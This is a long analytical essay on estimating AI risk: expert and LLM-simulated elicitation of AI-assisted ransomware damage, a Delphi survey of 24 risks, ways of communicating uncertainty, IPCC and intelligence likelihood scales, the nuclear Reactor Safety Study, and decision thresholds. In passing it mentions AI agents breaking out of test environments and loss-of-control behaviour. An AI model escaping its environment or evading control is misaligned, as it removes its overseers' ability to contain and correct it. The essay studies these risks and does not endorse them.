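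The damage per successful attack is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for the ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The evidence for these figures is mixed. Two companies that track ransom payments put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, but a large survey by a security firm implied at least 56%.

The researchers also checked their figures against one company's estimate that ransoms totaled $813 million in 2024. Their scenario implies that about 100 criminals collect roughly $20 million a year. Scaled up to the 3,000 or so people they think are in the business, that makes about $600 million, which is reasonably close. This supports the total but doesn't confirm the separate factors, since twice as many groups making half as many attempts would collect the same amount.

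Murray and colleagues also tested one of their expert reviewers. They sent him twelve probabilities with reasons, after falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This shows that he read the figures critically, but one reviewer's success is little evidence of how well experts would spot smaller errors.

### From test scores to damage

The researchers next estimated how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that an AI could solve every task up to a particular one. They then asked how many groups would attack with that AI's help and how likely those groups would be to succeed at each step.

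The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with ranges and written reasons. The experts answered everything twice, before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters.

Some links between benchmarks and factors are much weaker than others. An AI that can find flaws in real software will plausibly help criminals break into companies. But the researchers also used Cybench to predict the size of ransoms, though they conceded that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

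To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances for each, then draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the problem in Bates's simulations, which mixed different people's answers.

The human experts worked on only this scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five security specialists with different backgrounds. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets.

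| Quantity | Little use of AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Yearly damage | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The first column contains products of best guesses, while the others contain the peaks of lopsided distributions, so $102 million and $103 million don't show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues compared averages, which did rise.

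With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for yearly damage is about 200 times the bottom. If the range ran from every factor at its lowest value to every factor at its highest, the top would be nearly 30,000 times the bottom. The simulation gives a narrower range because it often combines a high value for one factor with a middling or low value for another.

The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack. They differed mostly about quantities such as the number of groups, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed most among themselves about these quantities. Their average for total damage was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so it depended heavily on a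 minority of very high values.

The written record contains some odd answers. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the baseline they were supposed to start from, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. These correlations show how far each expert allowed for disagreement but not who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

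In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts implied that current AI reduces the damage. They did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from the shape of their ranges. For a quantity such as the number of groups, the method calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

With a minimum of 4, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, the weighted average is 24. Lowering only the maximum, to 22, reduces the average to 11. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the average could fall even if they didn't think AI made attacks any less likely.

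Murray and colleagues rightly recommend against using the exact figures for decisions. Their results are more useful for deciding what to study next. Better data on how many groups exist and how often they attack would settle more of the disagreement than another estimate of whether an attacker can copy files.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covered a much wider range of risks in much less detail. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, including privacy violations, fraud, unemployment and AI-enabled weapons. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm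 on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They gave 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 16.6% for competition between developers. In the second scenario, where people take practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

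These figures are high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The risks aren't independent, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under at least two headings, and competition between developers causes harm mostly by making other risks worse. The answers therefore imply only that the overall chance is at least 21.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had implied a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 for a much lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The institute's question left out intangible harms, which may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely that both panels are well calibrated.

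The format may have pushed the estimates up. Someone who had no idea how severe a risk was, and so spread their probability evenly over the five levels, would give 20% to "catastrophic". The experts didn't simply do this, since their average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, while an even spread would give 3. But people also tend to avoid very small percentages, which could help explain why none of 24 very different risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that slightly different definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

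The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, makes the experts seem to agree more than they did. It describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and it narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree. If 50 to 150 experts rated this risk, the usual formula implies that individual answers typically differed from the average by 17 to 30 percentage points. Many experts must have given figures close to zero, and others far above 21.5%.

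The format affects a ranking less than it affects the percentages, because an error that affects every risk equally leaves the order unchanged. The study's finding that these experts worry more about dangerous capabilities than about most other risks therefore deserves more weight than its 21.5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Even the ranking is imprecise, since dangerous capabilities and competition had the same average severity.

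The experts also rated harm to AI systems themselves, although the scale had no category for it. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a judgement about its importance. An elicitation procedure will produce an average even when the experts can't make sense of the question, so readers should also read the written comments.

### Language models as the panel

Human panels are slow and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace them. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence analyst, and used another copy as the facilitator.

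The researchers couldn't check the estimates of real attacks, so they began with questions that had known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score. The panels' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

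When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, and on two of the benchmarks they became negatively correlated with the true scores. Naming the agents restored most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. The models evidently have information about which AI systems are strong, but this doesn't show that they have much information about criminals.

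Lorenz and Fritz then compared the simulated panels with human ones. In a pilot for the SaferAI work, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Because the human panels differed so much, a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

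On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average ransom by the share of victims who pay, both listed in the briefing, when the question was about the ransom alone. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning a human panel to fix the wording would have taken weeks. But researchers who reword only the questions on which the model disagrees with people will overstate the agreement, because they won't find the mistakes that happen to produce similar answers.

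Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise that used Cooke's method. For 2050 with high warming, the models' median was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. They then gave GPT-5.1 more recent observations, and its estimates fell by between 11% and 28%. This shows that researchers can update a simulated panel's estimates with little effort, although nobody yet knows whether the revision improved the forecast.

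Five copies of one model also vary much less than five people do. On the ransomware questions, copies with different backgrounds differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. Different models with the same background still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. A simulated panel should therefore include several models, and readers should see the first-round answers, because the final ones suggest more certainty than is justified.

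### Could AI risk have seed questions?

None of these studies weights experts by performance. The SaferAI simulation selects each expert equally often, Saeri and colleagues report panel averages, and Lorenz and Fritz use averages, medians and equal-weight pooling. SaferAI's experts did some calibration exercises as training, but these didn't affect how much their answers counted. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for structured elicitation "with calibration" and lists calibrated expert judgement among the priorities for future work.

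The easiest seed questions to write would ask about forthcoming evaluation results, such as the share of BountyBench tasks that a particular company's next model will solve. New results appear often, so a panel could answer a dozen of these questions and learn its scores within months. But the answers would be closely related, and one wrong assumption about the pace of AI progress could skew them all, as probably happened with the 2022 tournament's four AI questions. These seeds are relevant to whether an AI could help with a technical step in an attack, but have little bearing on how many criminals will use it, which is where the SaferAI experts disagreed most.

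Questions about incidents would fill some of that gap. An organiser could ask what total a named company will report for next year's ransom payments, or what recovery cost a named survey will report. The question has to name the publisher because sources differ. The figures can also change quickly, as in one survey where the average recovery cost fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. An expert who gives sensible ranges for such numbers probably understands how unstable cybercrime is, which is useful when estimating attackers and damage. However, most incident reports don't show whether AI made a difference. Murray and colleagues considered reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for robust analysis, and attackers and victims both have reasons to hide what happened.

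The most relevant seeds would come from human trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI. The experts would predict the difference in results beforehand. That difference is close to what the SaferAI panel had to estimate, and Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of such trials before the results are known. But trials are expensive, and the models they test soon become outdated. One trial could supply several seeds, such as the success rate on each part of the task, though these would be related too. Volunteers in a laboratory also differ from an experienced criminal gang, and nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers.

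An organiser could combine these questions and give each expert more than one score. Scores on the evaluation and trial questions could set the experts' weights for the technical steps, and scores on the incident questions could set their weights for the number of attackers and the damage. Each score would then rest on fewer questions and be noisier, so the scores would be better for spotting badly overconfident experts than for identifying the best one.

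For estimates of a catastrophe that kills a million people, these seed questions would test experts for general habits, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, and would test their judgment of some of the early steps toward the catastrophe. They wouldn't test whether an expert can judge how an unusually bad incident turns into a disaster on that scale.

### What an untested panel can still provide

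Even without seed questions, the SaferAI model lets readers calculate how their disagreements would change its damage estimate. Someone who believes that 56% of victims pay, rather than 30%, can raise the expected ransom from $165,000 to $308,000, which increases total damage by about 18%. Assuming 40 groups instead of 10 quadruples the damage. Readers can see that the number of groups matters far more and look for evidence about it. Hubinger's ">10%" comes with no comparable inputs to adjust.

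But dividing a question into parts works only if the parts cover the ways harm could happen. The cyber model leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and most of how defenders would respond. The researchers also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and probably understate rare, enormous losses, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, raised similar doubts after a workshop with 22 experts. The engineers of a nuclear plant can list most of the ways it might fail, but AI systems have many uses and work in settings that nobody has fully described. It is also hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists for all the quantities a detailed model needs. The EU's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced AI to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson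 and colleagues report no consensus on what those are. Some of them worked on the SaferAI model, so the doubts are shared by people who have used the approach.

Murray and colleagues believe that their method could extend to the risk of losing control of AI, but they acknowledge that this risk has no AI-free baseline. There would also be no ransom totals to check the answer against, and no obvious equivalent of the number of criminal groups. A panel could still divide the problem into steps, as Carlsmith did, and its members would learn where they disagree. But estimating each step would require the same kind of judgement as estimating a single p(doom), and discussion would not supply the missing observations.

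## How published numbers affect readers, and how other fields report weak estimates

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty about an estimate will make readers trust them less, while critics of p(doom) worry that readers trust any number too much. Researchers have tested the first worry fairly well, but the second much less.

### What a range does to trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether being open about uncertainty lowers trust. Four were online experiments with 4,249 people, and the fifth involved 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to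 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who produced it.

The table combines the four online experiments and gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and readers who saw only the single figure.

| Rating | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal caveat |
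|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A drop of 0.15 is small. About 56% of the readers who saw no range trusted the number more than the average reader who saw a range did, where 50% would mean no effect. For the verbal caveat, the figure is about 71%. The caveat may have reduced trust more because it set no limits. Readers who saw the range could tell that the unemployment figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than about 5%, but those who saw "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess how far off it might be.

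Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% on the BBC website made readers slightly more aware of the uncertainty and had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues then tested 10,519 people in several countries with a Covid-19 hospitalisation rate (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021). A verbal caveat slightly lowered trust in the source, but a numerical range did not. The published article, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, reports a similar pattern.

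AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is reasonable for official statistics, but a small loss of trust is good news only if the number deserves trust. In the third experiment, some people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted the figure about as much as people who saw 116,000 alone, even though the top of the range was more than twelve times the bottom.

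Readers also took little notice of how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the 1,484,000, people's ratings of the uncertainty hardly changed, perhaps because they couldn't tell a wide range from a narrow one without more context. If people read AI estimates the same way, they might treat "1% to 20%" much like "9% to 11%", and anyone publishing the wider range would need to say in words that it is wide.

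People who saw no central figure, only that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", did trust the numbers less than the control group, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. This is a reason to omit the central figure when it has little support, but only a modest one, because each version had about 150 readers and the researchers didn't repeat the comparison.

The experiments all concerned measurable facts about the past or present, mostly from official sources. A forecast of extinction isn't based on a measurement, and the forecaster may work for a company that readers already distrust. Every participant also saw a number, so the results can't show whether "10%" misleads people more than "a serious risk" does, which is what Gold's proposal to drop the numbers depends on.

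### Words and anchors

President Kennedy's misreading of "a fair chance" was not unusual. Reviewing earlier research, van der Bles and colleagues report that people differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that readers may also adjust the meaning of such words according to how bad they think the consequences would be. That adjustment might be large for human extinction, where the consequences could hardly be worse.

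Numerical ranges also leave some room for interpretation. In research that van der Bles and colleagues cite, people's existing beliefs about climate change and US gun laws affected how they read ambiguous ranges on those subjects. Someone who fears AI might likewise read "1% to 20%" as close to 20%, while a sceptic might read it as close to 1%.

A published number can influence later estimates. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect, called anchoring, occurred even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

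Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that experts can anchor on earlier values more than is justified, and suggested that each author write down a judgement privately before the group discussion. The first rounds of Delphi and IDEA have the same purpose. But a private first round can't remove the influence of a figure the experts read in the news years ago. If a survey finds that most AI researchers give about 10%, some may be repeating one another.

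It is unclear how strong this anchoring effect is for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, people who had thought closely about the subject hardly changed their estimates, even though their opponents gave very different figures. Members of the public are probably easier to anchor, since their answers changed enormously with the question format.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly showing readers a bare ">10%", a range, or a warning in words, then asking how much evidence they think the speaker has and what estimate they would give themselves. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while AI researchers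 answering a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the questions differed slightly. Comparing views before and after an event also can't separate the effect of a number from that of everything else people heard there.

### The climate panel's rules

Climate scientists have excellent data on some questions and very little on others, and the IPCC's 2010 guidance gives its report authors a common vocabulary for both. They first rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these ratings they derive a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". This confidence is close to what Keynes called weight, although his idea doesn't include agreement among experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, say that readers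 should not interpret confidence as a probability.

Likelihood is a separate scale for probabilities. For example, "likely" means 66% to 100%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. Which scale authors may use depends on how much they know.

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing, because the process is poorly understood | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
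| The direction of an effect, or its order of magnitude | A level of confidence, if possible |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise a level of confidence |
| A probability or a full distribution | The probability, if confidence in it is high or very high |

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors give neither a probability nor a level of confidence. They also must not use "about as likely as not", the phrase for 33% to 66%, to express ignorance. This rule conflicts with Alexander's suggestion that someone who knows nothing should say 50%.

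The rule keeps a guess from appearing next to a well-measured result in the same format, but it also removes numbers where readers might need them most. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that unlikely outcomes can matter greatly when the damage would be huge or irreversible. They encourage authors to describe such outcomes with numbers where possible and in words otherwise, though a poorly understood catastrophe can usually be described only in words.

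### The intelligence agencies' rules

US intelligence agencies have less freedom to withhold a judgement, because officials often have to respond to a foreign crisis within days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets rules for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts express likelihood on a seven-step scale, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and explain separately how confident they are in the basis for the judgement. They should say what causes the uncertainty and what new information would change it. They should not avoid a difficult judgement "to minimize the risk of being wrong".

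The directive has no rule like the IPCC's against giving a probability when confidence is low. An analyst can call an attack likely and say that the sources are poor, but only in separate sentences, because the directive forbids combining a likelihood and a confidence level in one. A paper from National Intelligence University reports that senior officials had found the combination confusing. It also found that the methods for setting confidence levels all relied mainly on the quality of the sources, but only some accounted for how many assumptions the analysts had made or whether someone might be deceiving them.

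According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency also began experimenting with percentages in two of its main publications in January 1976. The percentages gave the probability that a judgement was valid, which could easily blur the difference between how likely an event is and how good the analysis is.

Someone who reads both climate reports and intelligence reports has to learn two meanings for the same words.

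| Probability | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Exceptionally unlikely | No term, since the scale starts at 1% |
| 12% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

A panel reporting AI risk this way would need its own scale, since many estimates of AI risk are below 1%. Printing the number next to the word would be simpler.

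### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers argued about whether to publish probabilities based on thin evidence long before AI researchers did. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of how bad a major reactor accident could be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that some experts "absolutely refused to give a number" for the likelihood, because giving one would suggest that it could be quantified. The study therefore described an alarming accident without giving readers a realistic idea of how likely it was, which was useful to opponents of nuclear power.

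When the AEC tried to update the study in 1965, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. AEC officials considered these numbers far too optimistic. The likely damage had also grown because new reactors were larger. The AEC never published the update.

In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen for a much larger attempt. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling" because a reactor has thousands of safety components. When Rasmussen warned that the results might be quite inaccurate, Hanauer replied that they might have to learn by trying.

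Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts can then calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of valves and pumps, even if no reactor has ever melted down.

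The calculation depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they fail together about one time in 900. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and there was little data on how often such failures happened.

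The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team thought its accident probabilities could be about five times too high or too low. The study also estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in a US city.

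The meteor comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. The same summary gave each reactor a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that would cause about 170 cancers a year at first, with most of the cancers occurring over a few decades. Across 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 10,000, a hundred times the chance of the meteor strike. Both figures were available to readers, but the meteor comparison was much easier to remember.

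After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that their error bounds were "greatly understated" because of poor data on common-cause failures and bad statistics. Some of the study team's assumptions were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the panel had no reason to think the study had understated the risk itself.

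Lewis and colleagues still recommended wider use of the method. They said that where data was poor, analysts should use the trees to find out how accidents could happen, and should state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". They particularly disliked the executive summary, the part most people read, because it included too little about the uncertainty.

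In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Documents that an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to an appeal board that March show that NRC staff had earlier used the core-melt estimate as a benchmark when they proposed a safety target for accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down. They also show that most of the NRC's correspondence about the study had left out a proper account of the uncertainty. This is reliance on a published figure, not anchoring in the psychologists' sense, but it shows how a weak estimate can spread through an organisation that knows the estimate's weaknesses.

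### What the study got right and wrong

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and slowly let out cooling water, and operators misled by their instruments made the problem worse. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian says the accident revived risk assessment, which had been dead for two months.

Engineers had mostly worried about large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding in its research and regulation. Rasmussen's team also predicted that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, and the one at Three Mile Island released little radiation.

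It did not predict the exact sequence. Its analysis included no case in which operators misread a meter and so switched off pumps they needed. It also covered only two reactors, neither of the same design as the one at Three Mile Island.

The accident was some evidence that one in 20,000 was too low. If US commercial reactors had run for a total of 500 years by then, the published rate would give a 2.5% chance of a core melt, and a rate five times higher would give about 12%. But one partial melt is weak evidence about a rate, and later studies suggested that the risk had been overstated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends work for the electricity industry, concluded that the study's average results were probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the predictions with operating experience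 and questioned whether the error bounds were "greatly" understated. Bartel reports that a 1990 study with 15 more years of data found that plants were safer than Rasmussen's team had estimated. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, later called the frequencies "more or less right".

The study's largest errors probably came from accidents the team left out or dismissed. The team concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but the Lewis panel was unconvinced. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three core melts at Fukushima. In its 1990 study, the NRC also listed failures that engineers had barely recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps, and advised caution about any estimated core-damage rate below one in 100,000 a year.

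This history is a good reason to publish crude estimates along with the reasoning behind them, because engineers could use the ranking of accidents even when they distrusted the total. It is a much weaker reason to publish a p(doom) alone, since a single probability doesn't rank any risks. Rasmussen's team also had failure rates for real pumps and valves, whereas an AI researcher using the same method has to guess many of the equivalent numbers.

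### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest equivalent of a climate assessment for AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Governments commissioned it partly so that institutions could respond to AI risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood.

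The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes likelihood largely in words rather than numbers. It calls the direction of AI development "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It also describes several possible paths to 2030, including a slowdown and continued progress, according to *International AI safety report 2026* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely" and that current systems may show early signs of the relevant behaviour without being highly capable of it.

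This is a defensible choice for a document that has to represent so many experts. A single average would hide their disagreement, and newspapers would print it without the caveats. But "vary widely" could describe estimates from 1% to 5%, or from almost zero to almost certain, and a government acting in proportion to the likelihood would plan very differently in the two cases. The authors could solve this without endorsing any estimate by printing the spread of answers from an existing survey, with the question's wording and a description of who answered.

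### One estimate in the climate format

An assessor could apply the IPCC's rules to a p(doom) such as Hubinger's, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The assessor would first rate the evidence, almost certainly as limited, because there are no precedents and the models linking current AI to extinction are untested.

Agreement is clearly low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Its survey of AI experts found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Some people will give the unconcerned experts less weight for this reason, while others will suspect that worried people are more likely to study AI safety. The rating of agreement therefore depends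 partly on whose opinions the assessor counts.

With limited evidence and low agreement, the guidance permits only a sentence such as this:

*AI could cause human extinction within the next decade (limited evidence, low agreement).*

Readers learn from the label that the estimate has little behind it and that other experts reject it, which ">10%" alone doesn't show. But the label would be the same if Hubinger's credence were 0.01% or 60%, and it wouldn't change if he doubled his estimate next year. The opposite claim, that AI will not cause extinction within the decade, would also get the same label, so a reader who knows only the label can't tell which claim the experts find more plausible.

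The format works better when the assessor splits the subject into several findings, as the guidance recommends for outcomes that depend on one another. The ratings below are only examples.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | What the authors could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents have broken out of test environments | Robust | High | A statement of fact |
| AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | Medium | High | A level of confidence, or possibly a probability |
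| AI will cause human extinction within a decade | Limited | Low | The ratings only |

The second finding gets a high rating for agreement because both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate thought something like it was very likely. Unlike Hubinger's single figure, a list of separate findings shows that experts disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about whether it will kill everyone.

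The US intelligence format would keep some of the information in the probability but might mislead readers in a different way. If ">10%" means about 12%, an analyst using the official wording would write that extinction within a decade is "very unlikely", then say in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement. That wording would sound reassuring, even though the same credence alarmed millions of people when it was given as a number.

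Neither system was designed for estimates like this one, but an assessor could combine the useful parts of both. The result might read: "Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at more than 10%. The evidence is limited and agreement among experts is low. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%." The last figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated with Metaculus forecasts from March 2026. This statement is longer than a headline, and journalists could still quote only its first sentence. But a reader who saw all of it would know how worried Hubinger is and how little evidence there is to check the estimate against.

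## When a rough estimate is enough to act on

Someone who knows how worried Hubinger is, and how little evidence supports his estimate, may still have to decide whether to pay for a precaution. Often they need to know only whether the probability is above a certain level, not its exact value.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss *L*, and a measure costing *C* would remove a share *r* of the risk. If the disaster has a probability *p* without the measure, the expected loss is *pL* without it and (1 − *r*)*pL* + *C* with it. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss should therefore take the measure when

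*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a programme would halve the chance of it happening this year. If the programme costs $200 million, it breaks even when the disaster's probability is 0.2 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.04%. If it costs $5 billion, it breaks even at 1%. The table shows the results for people whose estimates run from 0.1% to 10%.

| Probability of the disaster | Expected loss avoided | Net gain if the programme costs $200 million | Net gain if it costs $5 billion |
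|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $4.8 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $50 billion | $49.8 billion | $45 billion |

At $200 million, all these people should buy the programme, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. A study that moved someone's estimate from 10% to 0.1% wouldn't change what they should do, so more precision wouldn't help with this decision. Nor would it help if the price were high enough. At $60 billion, the programme breaks even at 12%, so everyone in the range should refuse it.

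At $5 billion, people at opposite ends of the range should make opposite choices. Under the permissive rules for imprecise credences, someone who held the whole range could make either choice.

### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much better you can expect a decision to turn out if you learn something before making it. Suppose Helen has to decide whether to buy the $5 billion programme. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%, so she puts the overall chance of the disaster at 2.08%. If she has to decide now, she should buy the programme, with an expected net gain of $5.4 billion.

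With a perfect study, she would buy it only if the risk was 10%. There is an 80% chance that the study would stop her from spending $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion, a net saving of $4.5 billion. The study is therefore worth 0.8 × $4.5 billion, or $3.6 billion.

A study that gave the right answer nine times in ten would be worth about $2.3 billion to her. One that was right only six times in ten would be worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave her credence at about 1.5%, still above the break-even point, and she would buy the programme anyway.

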